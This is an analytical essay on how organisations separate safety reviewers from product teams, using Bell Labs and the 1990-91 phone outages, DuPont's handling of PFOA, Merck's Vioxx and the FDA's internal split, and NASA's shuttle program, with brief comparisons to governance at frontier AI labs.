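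Two groups can be separate because they have different managers or because they work in different places. Morton called these separations barriers and the corresponding connections bonds, and he wanted to pair each barrier with a bond. Researchers and development engineers at Bell Labs, for instance, had different managers but often worked in the same buildings. Western Electric was a different company, so the Labs put some development engineers in branch laboratories inside its factories. These engineers worked far from the researchers but had the same employer.

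Morton thought two barriers would stop ideas from getting through. With two bonds, the stronger group could take over the other, and a factory's daily emergencies might leave researchers no time for research. Laboratories had placed staff in factories before he set out his rule. An index to the first two volumes of Bell Telephone Laboratories' *Bell Laboratories Record* (1925) lists an article about a cable development outpost at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory.

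Bell's quality specialists had a similar mixture of barrier and bond. They didn't report to the factory manager, but they visited the factory and studied its records. By contrast, OpenAI's 2026 merger gave safety reviewers and researchers both a common boss and closer daily contact, so by Morton's rule little stops research priorities from taking over. Google created a barrier by moving its weapons testers to Global Affairs, and the promised access to DeepMind has to serve as the bond.

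### What the 1984 break-up changed

Judge Harold Greene approved a settlement of the government's antitrust suit against AT&T in August 1982 and a detailed reorganization plan a year later. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies (Congressional Research Service, 1984), which became part of seven regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance network, its factories and much of Bell Labs, while the regional companies had to create a joint laboratory, soon known as Bellcore (*Telcordia Technologies, Inc*).

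The designer and the manufacturer therefore stayed together, but the customers left. This was awkward for the Quality Assurance Center, whose main job had been to represent those customers. The Center stayed with AT&T, and in 1987 it wrote a manual to help research and development managers carry out the company's quality policy (AT&T, 1987). Customers began to do more of their own checking. BellSouth Services, part of one of the regional companies, reviewed AT&T's quality program under 14 headings, including design changes, manufacturing controls and nonconforming material.

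This gave the customers more power in one way. The regional companies could take their business elsewhere, and they grew more concerned about the quality and features of what they bought, according to *A Vendor-Customer Relationship to Improve Product Quality*. But an outside customer may find it harder to learn why a designer made a particular choice. Bellcore gave the seven companies some shared expertise until they sold Bellcore for a reported $700 million (Kotelly, 1997, *New owner to unleash Bellcore expertise*).

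A former Bell Labs researcher told Physics Today, in *Is legendary Bell Labs the US’s gold standard for innovation*, that money from the regional operating companies had supported basic research but disappeared after the Bell System's break-up.

### The telephone failures of 1990 and 1991

On January 15, 1990, AT&T's long-distance network broke down for nine hours. Almost half of the calls placed through AT&T failed, and the company lost more than $60 million in unconnected calls, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*. A software bug had spread trouble between switches as they exchanged information about a switch that had failed.

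This outage is weak evidence against the break-up. AT&T still had Bell Labs and its own factories, and it ran the network that failed, so any loss of knowledge at a handoff happened inside one company. Competition may have made AT&T hurry, though. In *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight*, Noam (1991) told a House subcommittee that competition had led to faster introduction of new software, with shorter testing periods.

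The failures of summer 1991 fit the break-up story better. On June 10, new signaling equipment failed at Pacific Bell in Los Angeles. On June 26, similar equipment failed at Pacific Bell again and at Bell Atlantic, around Washington and Baltimore. Pittsburgh and San Francisco had failures in early July. Both companies had bought the equipment from DSC Communications, a Texas firm outside the old Bell System.

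DSC had found a fault in a software update and sent out a short correction, or patch. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) reports that a DSC employee typed a 6 instead of a D in a line of 23 characters. The company's chairman described the employee as conscientious and one of its top programmers. Finding the mistake took 200 people at headquarters several days. In a news report reproduced by NSTA, an association of science teachers, a DSC vice president explained that the company had sent out the software without major testing because it judged the changes too small to need it. Most small changes are harmless, but DSC left the job of recognizing the exceptions to the people who wanted to send out the fix.

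Telephone companies also failed to warn each other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that key operations staff at Bell Atlantic had not known about the June 10 failure in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. Federal investigators thought sharing information could have prevented or at least limited the later outages. In the old Bell System, a field engineer in California would probably have reported such a failure to the Labs, where colleagues could have warned the other operating companies, but by 1991 no single department had that job.

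In September, a power failure at an AT&T switching center in New York disrupted air traffic control, and 1,174 flights were canceled or delayed. Noam complained that nobody was responsible for the network from end to end, and he wanted the FCC to provide "some of the glue" that the old AT&T had supplied.

The FCC did some of this. In December 1991 it set up the Network Reliability Council, whose members included the chief executives of most major telephone companies. From early 1992, companies had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and affected 50,000 or more customers within 90 minutes, and send a full written report within 30 days. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), an investigation for Congress, notes that the FCC previously had little information about outages. The council could recommend improvements, and the reports made failures harder to ignore, but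 neither gave an engineer the power to hold back a software update.

### How much did reliability suffer?

For 1990 and 1991, GAO counted 1,006 outages that affected about 69 million customers. Software problems caused 198 of these outages, which affected 37 million customers, more than half the total. From April to September 1990, 24 outages were large enough for the FCC's later reporting rule. That number rose to 43 in the same months of 1991 and 54 in 1992.

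Kuhn (1997) reached a more reassuring conclusion in "Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network". He studied outages that companies reported to the FCC from April 1992 to March 1994, and multiplied the number of customers each outage affected by its length in minutes. On this measure, software errors accounted for only 2 percent of the downtime. Mistakes by telephone company staff accounted for 14 percent, acts of nature for 18 percent and overloads for 44 percent. The network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time.

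Several differences help reconcile these findings. Kuhn began counting after the major failures of 1990 and 1991. His measure also gives more weight to an outage's length than GAO's count of customers does, and software outages tend to be short. A few very large failures can also dominate a two-year total, and one outage accounted for 21.7 million of GAO's 37 million customers. Kuhn's figure for overloads is probably too high because companies reported everyone a facility served, not just the people whose calls failed.

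Kuhn attributes the network's reliability to its ability to reroute calls, to operators who can step in at any hour, and to software that detects and corrects errors, which he says made up about half of the software in telephone switches. These strengths survived the break-up.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the break-up. Telephone companies were replacing older switches with computers at the same time, and fiber-optic cables were concentrating more calls on fewer lines. Kraushaar's *Update on Quality of Service for the Bell Operating Companies* reports that the FCC's other measures of service at these companies generally improved or stayed above their 1985 levels through 1990. The clearest case against the break-up is only that Bell Atlantic did not hear about Pacific Bell's failure in time.

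Bell's experience also concerns reliability more than physical harm. Its quality staff spent most of their time on equipment that didn't work properly or wore out too soon. Telephone failures can still be dangerous, and the June 1991 outage caused problems at Los Angeles' 911 emergency center, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Outages Show Hazards of New Technology*. DuPont's toxicologists, by contrast, had to decide whether a useful chemical might be making people ill, possibly years after exposure.

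### What Haskell learned about PFOA

DuPont founded the Haskell Laboratory in 1935, after workers in its dye factories developed bladder cancer. Wilhelm Hueper, a pathologist at the laboratory, showed that the dye ingredient beta-naphthylamine caused bladder tumors in dogs. DuPont dismissed him in 1937 and continued making the chemical into the 1950s.

The letterhead on McKusick's *Discussion of Fluorochemicals with 3M* shows that Haskell later belonged to DuPont's Central Research and Development Department. Its toxicologists were therefore outside the business that made Teflon. PFOA, which DuPont called C8, helped keep Teflon from clumping during manufacture. DuPont bought PFOA from 3M and used it for decades at the Washington Works factory near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

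In the early 1960s, DuPont's toxicologists found that the chemical enlarged the livers of laboratory animals, and they advised colleagues to handle it with extreme care. DuPont and 3M scientists also compared what they knew about related chemicals. McKusick recorded a meeting at which a DuPont employee described blood tests of workers at another factory, Chambers Works. These workers' levels were normal, unlike those of 3M's workers, and a review of medical records found no harm, so DuPont had stopped testing there.

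A chronology compiled by DuPont (1983) lists a program from August 1980 to reduce workers' exposure to C8 at the Washington Works through engineering changes and protective equipment, and to continue sampling their blood. A review of medical records had found "no conclusive evidence of health problems". In March 1981, 3M told DuPont that C8 had caused birth defects in an experiment on female rats that were fed the chemical. DuPont promptly reassigned all female employees who might be exposed.

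DuPont listed further steps in a separate chronology of 1981. In April, women who could not have children received medical approval to return to Teflon work. In May, the company began taking blood samples from men starting jobs in the Teflon division, and Haskell started more toxicity tests. In June, the factory's medical superintendent called local obstetricians. The toxicologists' knowledge reached people who could act on it, and they acted within weeks to protect one group of workers.

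DuPont also found birth defects in two of seven children born to exposed workers, according to a 2003 complaint to the Environmental Protection Agency by EWG, an environmental campaign group. An employee, Fayerweather, had proposed a study of birth defects, but DuPont did not continue it. The company's medical director, Bruce Karrh, later testified that he had asked another doctor to evaluate the matter and that this doctor was satisfied the problem was not work-related. The doctor never wrote a report, and Karrh did not recall discussing how the doctor had reached his decision, according to a news article reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen. The doctor may have been right, but without a written report nobody could check his reasoning or easily reopen the question.

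### The 1984 decision

In 1984, DuPont tested tap water from the Little Hocking Water Association in Ohio, across the river from the Washington Works, and found C8. DuPont kept testing until at least 1989 but did not tell the community, the water utility or state regulators, according to EWG's *DuPont Hid Teflon Pollution For Decades*. Residents' lawyers obtained the company's documents through a lawsuit.

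At least eleven DuPont officials met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, on May 22, 1984, to discuss the chemical C8. According to a memo of the meeting quoted by EWG, there was a consensus that the deciding issue was "one of corporate image, and corporate liability". The officials considered how much extra liability DuPont would take on if it did nothing, "as we are already liable for the past 32 years of operation". The memo's writer expected the legal and medical departments to favor eliminating C8.

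DuPont kept using C8. The memo suggests that managers had understood the experts and expected them to object. The two groups' interests conflicted, at what Carlile would call a pragmatic boundary. Business managers could weigh medical advice against the cost of changing how they made a profitable product. When 3M decided in 2000 to stop making the chemical, citing safety and environmental concerns, DuPont began producing its own.

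### The settlements and DuPont's defense

The Environmental Working Group (EWG) accused DuPont of breaking the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks from their chemicals. The EPA brought a case in 2004, and in December 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

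A court had already approved a separate settlement with local residents in February 2005. It would cost DuPont $108 million at first, and possibly hundreds of millions more if independent scientists linked C8 to disease, according to *DuPont Shareholders Know More*. The residents and DuPont agreed on three epidemiologists, who formed the C8 Science Panel. The panel used medical information and blood samples from about 69,000 people to assess whether C8 was more likely than not linked to each disease among the residents covered by the settlement.

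In 2011 and 2012, the panel reported "probable links" with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure caused by pregnancy. It did not find a probable link with birth defects. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off from its chemicals business, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 lawsuits.

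DuPont's defense was that it had followed the law, protected its workers and found no conclusive evidence of harm to people. The defense is strongest on birth defects. Two cases among seven children are alarming, but such a small group can't show what caused them, and the panel's much larger investigation did not support the early fear. DuPont had also moved the women as a precaution, before it knew whether the result in rats applied to people.

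The argument is much weaker for the tap water. While DuPont kept the test results to itself, residents could not reduce their exposure or ask their own doctors about it. "No conclusive evidence" is also a weak defense, because DuPont had dropped a study that might have produced some. Its managers knew in 1984 that C8 had harmed laboratory animals and was in workers' blood and a public water supply. That was enough to justify telling the EPA and the water utility, even though the managers could not have known what the Science Panel would find almost 30 years later.

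### A formal say and expert advice

Bell's quality department could keep a failed lot at the factory by withholding its agreement to release it. DuPont's toxicologists had to persuade the business to stop using C8, and unless someone did, the company went on using it. No decision required the toxicologists' signature, even if they were respected, well funded and right.

It was also far easier for Bell than for DuPont to give its reviewers this power. Refusing one lot of equipment might delay a delivery, whereas giving up C8 threatened a profitable business. Bell's inspectors could check equipment against a specification and an agreed limit on defects, while DuPont's toxicologists had to judge an uncertain risk to people from animal studies. Nobody knows how Bell's managers would have treated a quality department that wanted to withdraw an entire product line.

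A Bell operating company with a faulty switch could complain to a field engineer, which might lead to a better design, but people in Little Hocking could not complain about C8 because they did not know it was in their water. Giving Haskell a veto over the use of C8 would have helped only if its toxicologists had also received the water tests, and residents would still have depended on DuPont to tell them the results.

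## Merck, Vioxx and the split between drug approval and drug safety

DuPont's toxicologists could only advise the managers who used C8. Drug companies face a stricter system because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA therefore has strong authority to stop a drug before it goes on sale, but in the Vioxx years it had much less control afterward. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, more than 80 million people had taken it by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

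### How a drug reaches patients

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, the company must submit its plans to the FDA, which can put a trial on hold. Phase 1 trials mainly study doses and side effects, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. The company usually designs and pays for the trials, but an ethics committee has to approve them. Large trials often also have an outside safety board, which sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

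The company then applies to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers approve it if they judge that its known benefits outweigh its known risks. They can't know all the risks, as GAO explained in *Drug Safety* (2006). Trials usually enroll too few people to detect rare side effects, often end before long-term harm appears, and tend to leave out patients who have other illnesses or take other medicines.

Once the drug is on sale, the company's marketing staff encourage doctors to prescribe it, while its safety staff collect reports of side effects. The company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that the label doesn't mention. Doctors and patients can also report side effects, but they don't have to. The evidence about a drug can become less reliable just as its use spreads from a few thousand closely watched trial patients to millions of ordinary ones. Voluntary reports are especially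 poor at revealing a risk like heart attack, which is common among older people anyway.

### Heart attacks in two Merck trials

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. It ran a trial called VIGOR in 1999 and 2000 to prove this advantage. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results for 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took a high dose of Vioxx and the rest took naproxen, for a median of nine months. The Vioxx patients had fewer than half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4 percent of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients.

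VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favored the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen, like aspirin, can make blood less likely to clot. But to account for the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent roughly four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

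The published figures also left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking Vioxx. Five years later, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported the full count of 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The missing cases raised the estimated risk with Vioxx from 4.25 to 5 times the risk with naproxen. A July 2000 memo showed that at least two of the article's authors knew about these cases more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

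The authors replied in 2006 that the three heart attacks came after the trial's cutoff date for heart data. The editors were not persuaded, partly because the trial had kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx looked better, for another month. The missing cases didn't change the overall picture much, but they weakened the article's reassuring suggestion that the heart problem was concentrated in the 4 percent of patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin. All three missing patients were outside that group.

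The FDA had received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and published updated figures in 2001, so it knew more than the journal's readers did. But the finding did not appear on Vioxx's label until April 2002, because the FDA generally had to negotiate label changes with the company. Meanwhile, as Berman (2021) recounts in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, Merck was marketing Vioxx aggressively and asking the FDA to approve it for rheumatoid arthritis as well.

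In April 2001, Merck combined the results of two trials of Vioxx in Alzheimer's disease and found a significant increase in deaths. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a review of documents from the lawsuits, which found that Merck did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA or publish it. The articles on the two trials described the drug as "well tolerated".

A trial with a different purpose settled the question. In 2000 Merck began a trial called APPROVe to test whether Vioxx would prevent growths in the bowel from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) compared 1,287 patients who took a standard dose of Vioxx with 1,299 who took a placebo. The Vioxx group had 21 heart attacks and the placebo group had 9. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood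 clots totaled 46 in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group, a difference of about seven extra cases a year for every 1,000 patients.

The outside safety board and the trial's steering committee recommended stopping APPROVe, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004. Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, the extra risk could not be explained by a protective effect of naproxen. Bresalier and colleagues also wrote that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which would have been some comfort to people who had taken the drug briefly. The journal corrected the article in 2006 because it had named the wrong statistical test for that claim, and the test it named did not give a significant result.

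APPROVe is good evidence for outside safety boards. But patients had gone without an answer about Vioxx's effect on the heart since VIGOR, and it came from a trial that Merck had set up to find a new use for the drug. The FDA had no general power to order a trial of that effect.

### A trial that marketing may have designed

Merck ran another trial, ADVANTAGE, around the time Vioxx went on sale. About 600 primary care physicians gave Vioxx or naproxen to more than 5,500 patients with osteoarthritis for three months. The stated aim was to compare the drugs' effects on the stomach.

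*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) concluded from Merck's internal documents that the trial's main purpose was to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx. It found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled the data, and that the company had hidden this purpose from the patients, the doctors and the ethics committees. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Drug maker Merck’s marketing project passed off as research, physicians say* (2008) that the marketing staff chose doctors they thought would be influential and later checked how often those doctors prescribed the drug.

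Some of the documents are strong evidence of a marketing purpose. An award nomination praised marketing employees for a trial meant to "accelerate uptake" of Vioxx. One employee wrote, "It may be a seeding study, but let's not call it that". Edward Scolnick, head of research at Merck Research Laboratories, called studies of this kind "intellectually redundant" and "extremely dangerous" because their findings could prompt questions from the FDA.

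Merck strongly disputed the article. In *Bad seed?* (2008), Merck's head of scientific affairs, Jonathan Edelman, said that the medical and scientific affairs department of the US Human Health division had designed the trial, and that the company's heads of clinical research, biostatistics and regulatory affairs had approved it. He thought the trial addressed a real scientific question, because earlier trials had not compared the drugs in ordinary doctors' offices. He said that the employee who wrote about a "seeding study" worked in public affairs and did not understand the term, and that Scolnick had been complaining about the trial's heart results, not its purpose.

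This last explanation isn't very convincing, because "redundant" is an odd word for a heart result. But Hill and colleagues had a conflict of interest too, because they found the documents while working as paid consultants for people suing Merck. The 100 or so relevant documents they picked from a database of roughly a million show what some employees thought the trial was for, but not how everyone involved saw it. Hill also accepted that the science was sound.

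Even by Merck's account, the staff who designed ADVANTAGE worked in the same division as the marketers. The trade publication MM+M quoted Merck's complaint that Hill and colleagues had failed to distinguish between that division's scientific and marketing departments. The distinction matters, but both departments still answered to the same boss, who was responsible for selling drugs.

The rheumatologist Jeffrey Lisse was first author on the journal article about ADVANTAGE. He said that Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft and then sent it to him for editing. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the published results omitted some of the patients' deaths. Lisse said he had relied on the heart data that Merck gave him. He could not check what Merck had left out, even though an outside scientist's name on an article suggests an independent check.

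### Merck's defense

Merck's board set up a committee of outside directors in November 2004 to investigate the senior managers. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge who worked at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. He and his staff of 14 lawyers and six assistants spent 20 months interviewing employees and reading documents, and Merck published their report in September 2006. It was more than 1,700 pages long and cost the company about $22 million.

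Martin found no basis for the claim that senior managers had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. He concluded that they had "acted with integrity" and had legitimate reasons for their decisions, given what they knew at the time (Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006)). But he criticized some "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the danger (FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*). Merck spokesman Heinley had gone further in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), calling any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false".

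Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who had no part in the Vioxx cases, said of law firms in Martin's position, "We're not paid to be impartial" (Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*). People suing Merck tried to obtain Martin's drafts and interview notes, but a federal judge refused, ruling that the notes were protected because Martin had done the work mainly to help Merck's board with possible litigation (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*, 2007). He also pointed out that the plaintiffs could question the same employees and read the same company documents.

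Martin may well have been right about the managers' intentions, since in 2000 a person could honestly believe that naproxen protected the heart. But the board had asked whether senior people knowingly did wrong, a much narrower question than whether Merck was organized to catch their mistakes. The company could accept a convenient explanation and wait four years for a trial that could test it without anyone being dishonest. By September 2006, Merck faced more than 14,200 lawsuits and had won four trials and lost four. The following year it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims, without admitting fault.

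### Which companies abandon a weak drug

Vioxx earned Merck $2.5 billion in 2003, so the company had a strong reason to hope the heart problem wasn't real. The economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied a similar reluctance at an earlier stage of drug development in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004). They followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002 and compared established companies with younger ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug.

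The younger companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase 1 to Phase 2, but their Phase 2 results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase 3 or win approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to give it up, whereas managers with several can drop the weak ones.

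This explanation is plausible, and the finding about cash supports it, since a manager with cash can keep funding a drug in the hope that it works. But the researchers could only observe which companies had which drugs. Younger companies may choose riskier ideas, which would fail more often even if their managers were sensible. The study also measures how drugs progressed through trials, so it can't show whether weak candidates harmed more patients.

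Merck was an established company with many products, the type that Guedj and Scharfstein found more willing to give up on an experimental drug. But its trouble with Vioxx came after approval, a stage their study doesn't cover. A large company loses much less by giving up an experimental drug than by giving up a bestseller. A frontier lab that depends on one flagship model could find it hard to stop both because it has few alternatives and because it is already selling the model.

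### Two offices inside the FDA

The FDA was supposed to provide the independence that Merck's own staff lacked. Two of its offices dealt with drugs after approval. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved the drugs, also decided what to do if a safety problem appeared. The much smaller Office of Drug Safety studied side effects and gave advice. GAO compared the two offices using figures for fiscal year 2005.

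| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Role after approval | Decides on safety action | Advises |
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Part paid from drug company fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Evidence it mostly used | Clinical trials | Reports of side effects, studies of people using the drug |

The difference in evidence led to disagreements. Doctors in the Office of New Drugs focused on what a drug could do for patients with a particular disease, and trusted randomized trials. The safety office's epidemiologists were concerned with what happened when millions of people took the drug, and often had no trial to rely on. Lawrence and Lorsch would have expected disagreements between two departments with such different work.

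David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, described the arrangement to a Senate committee in November 2004. He and colleagues had spent nearly three years studying patients of the health care company Kaiser Permanente. They found that high-dose Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death 3.7-fold compared with Celebrex, a rival drug, and lower doses raised it 1.5-fold. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) said managers pressed him to change his conclusions before he presented them at a conference in August. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested by email that he change them because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor".

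Graham argued that the Office of New Drugs had a conflict of interest, because acting against a drug meant questioning its own decision to approve it. He also objected that the office failed to protect patients when it required evidence of harm before acting against a drug that was as strong as the statistical evidence of benefit it rightly required before approval.

Graham's complaint about structure is persuasive, but VIGOR is an awkward example for his point about statistics. The difference in heart attacks was already statistically significant in 2000, and the argument was about its cause. The safety office also wasn't always the more worried of the two offices. In 2001 its staff analyzed reports of heart problems among Vioxx users and concluded that the data could not show that the drug was responsible. Graham called his own office's managers the second greatest obstacle to dealing with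 safety problems, so giving them more power might not have helped him in 2004.

His estimates of the harm are also uncertain, though even the lowest would be a disaster. His own study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the US. He thought that was far too low, and used the results of the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to estimate between 88,000 and 139,000. To do so, he assumed that ordinary users faced the same extra risk as the trial patients, although the two groups differed in age, health and length of treatment.

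### What GAO found

GAO's findings support much of what Graham said about the FDA's structure. In fiscal year 2004, the safety office's main surveillance division completed about 600 reports, and the Office of New Drugs had requested 71 percent of them. Only 7 percent were on subjects the division had chosen itself. Staff complained that their reports fell into a "black hole." The safety office couldn't give GAO a summary of the safety actions its staff had recommended in 2004 because it didn't track them. The office had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary.

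The two offices could disagree for months. In March 2004, safety staff recommended the strongest type of warning for the painkiller Bextra after finding that serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common as with similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs asked for another analysis and agreed about five months later. In 2005, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, partly because of these reactions.

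Some safety staff could not present their findings to the outside experts who advise the FDA. At a 2003 committee meeting on the arthritis drug Arava, the Office of New Drugs presented its own safety analysis and kept out the staff who wanted the drug withdrawn. A year later, the office stopped an epidemiologist from presenting evidence that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behavior in children. The office's director and the director of the FDA's drug center later told GAO that this had been a mistake.

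GAO did not judge who was right about the science, and its four case studies can't show how often the offices clashed. The Office of New Drugs kept the safety staff away from the committee on Arava because it thought that some of the patients did not really have acute liver failure or that something other than the drug had caused it. The two offices could reasonably have argued this in front of the committee, but the Office of New Drugs decided the dispute itself, even though it was one of the parties.

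### Approvals near a deadline

The Office of New Drugs also had deadlines for its decisions. The FDA had agreed to them under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, in return for fees from drug companies that it used to hire more reviewers. Patients got new medicines sooner, but a reviewer with doubts had less time to investigate them.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs of this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the new deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and new boxed warnings, than drugs it approved at other times.

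FDA staff challenged the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues published corrected figures in July 2008. These replace the original article's odds ratios, which people still quote. The team stood by its conclusion that drugs approved close to a deadline had more problems later.

The comparison has an advantage over a single case like Vioxx because it covers many drugs and does not start from a known disaster. But it can't show that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may take longer over drugs that already look doubtful, so more of the risky ones would reach the deadline anyway. The FDA also withdraws few drugs for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful can change the result a lot. The bunching itself is easier to interpret, and it suggests that deadlines affected when reviewers made their decisions. OpenAI's David Robinson had a similar worry about going from one launch to the next.

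### What changed after Vioxx

The FDA created a Drug Safety Oversight Board in 2005 to advise the head of its drug center. The center supplied 11 of the board's voting members, including three from the safety office and three from the Office of New Drugs, and no member could vote on a drug they had helped to review or approve. These rules addressed part of the conflict of interest, but the board did not track the safety office's recommendations.

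Some people wanted a completely separate safety office. At the 2004 hearing, Sandra Kweder of the Office of New Drugs called this "an idea worth looking carefully at", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004). In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, instead recommended putting someone from the existing safety office on the review team for each new drug. It also recommended giving that office and the Office of New Drugs joint authority over safety action after approval.

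The review's proposal for joint authority had advantages, although Graham had told the senators to expect nothing useful from it. A separate office would have been free of the approving office's conflict of interest, but its staff might have known less about how a drug behaved in trials. Under joint authority, safety staff could learn about the drug before approval and still have a formal say afterward. The risk was deadlock, which somebody above both offices would have to settle.

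Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007. A few months earlier, GAO had told Congress in *Drug Safety* (2007) that the FDA still needed to improve its decisions about drugs on the market. The law let the agency require new studies of a drug after approval, order changes to its label, and fine companies that refused. The FDA could also require a company to follow a plan for managing a drug's risks, for example by limiting who could prescribe it. The law required the agency to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million people by 2012, so that it would depend less on voluntary reports. Companies also had to publish more of their trial results.

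Under these rules, the FDA could have ordered Merck to run a heart trial after VIGOR and forced a label change within months. The law mostly gave the FDA more power over drug companies. It did not give the safety office independent authority over the Office of New Drugs, so it would have done less for Graham, whose difficulty in 2004 was with his own agency.

### Europe's named person for drug safety

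European Union law requires any company that sells medicines there to have, at all times, a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of medicines for harm. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's system for collecting and assessing reports of side effects. The company gives regulators the person's name and contact details. Since 2012, the company has also had to give the person enough authority to influence how the monitoring works.

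The US has no equivalent rule. A European regulator with a question about a side effect knows whom to call, and that person can't easily say another department was responsible. That person's job resembles that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, except that the law requires it and it comes with a recognized relationship with a regulator. A safety specialist who can speak to the regulator directly has a little more protection from a manager who would prefer to wait.

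But the qualified person is still the company's employee or contractor, and the rules don't give that person the right to withdraw a drug. An earlier version of the requirement was in force while Vioxx was sold in Europe, and the drug stayed on sale there until Merck withdrew it worldwide.

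## NASA's space shuttle: a research vehicle treated as operational

Unlike a drug company, which has to convince the FDA before a new drug goes from trials to general use, NASA had no outside regulator to convince that the space shuttle had finished testing. On July 4, 1982, after the shuttle's fourth flight, President Ronald Reagan announced that the fleet would be "fully operational" from the next one. NASA later lost two shuttles and their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. Investigators of both accidents concluded that NASA had treated an experimental vehicle as a routine one, and that its safety staff had too little influence.

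### Operational after four flights

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons why NASA declared the shuttle operational early, neither related to how safely it flew. NASA wanted the president to approve a space station, which would not go ahead while the shuttle was still in development. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites.

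NASA tested the engines, boosters, fuel tank and orbiter (the winged part that carries the crew) separately on the ground, and relied on mathematical models to certify the assembled vehicle. Unlike earlier American spacecraft, the shuttle made no orbital test flight without a crew. In 1975, planners expected to prepare a returning orbiter for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 it took 67 days on average. Engineers were still learning about the vehicle from every flight while managers tried to increase the number of flights.

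The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that several safety and quality offices lost staff or capability after NASA declared the shuttle operational. NASA had apparently assumed that routine flights would need less checking. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight office after the accident, said, "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program". He may have been right about the engineers, but the cuts to the safety offices suggest that some people at NASA did treat the shuttle as operational.

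### *Challenger* and the "silent safety program"

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the boosters. The evening before, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had argued over whether it was safe to launch in the cold forecast for the morning. More senior NASA managers did not hear about the argument before the launch.

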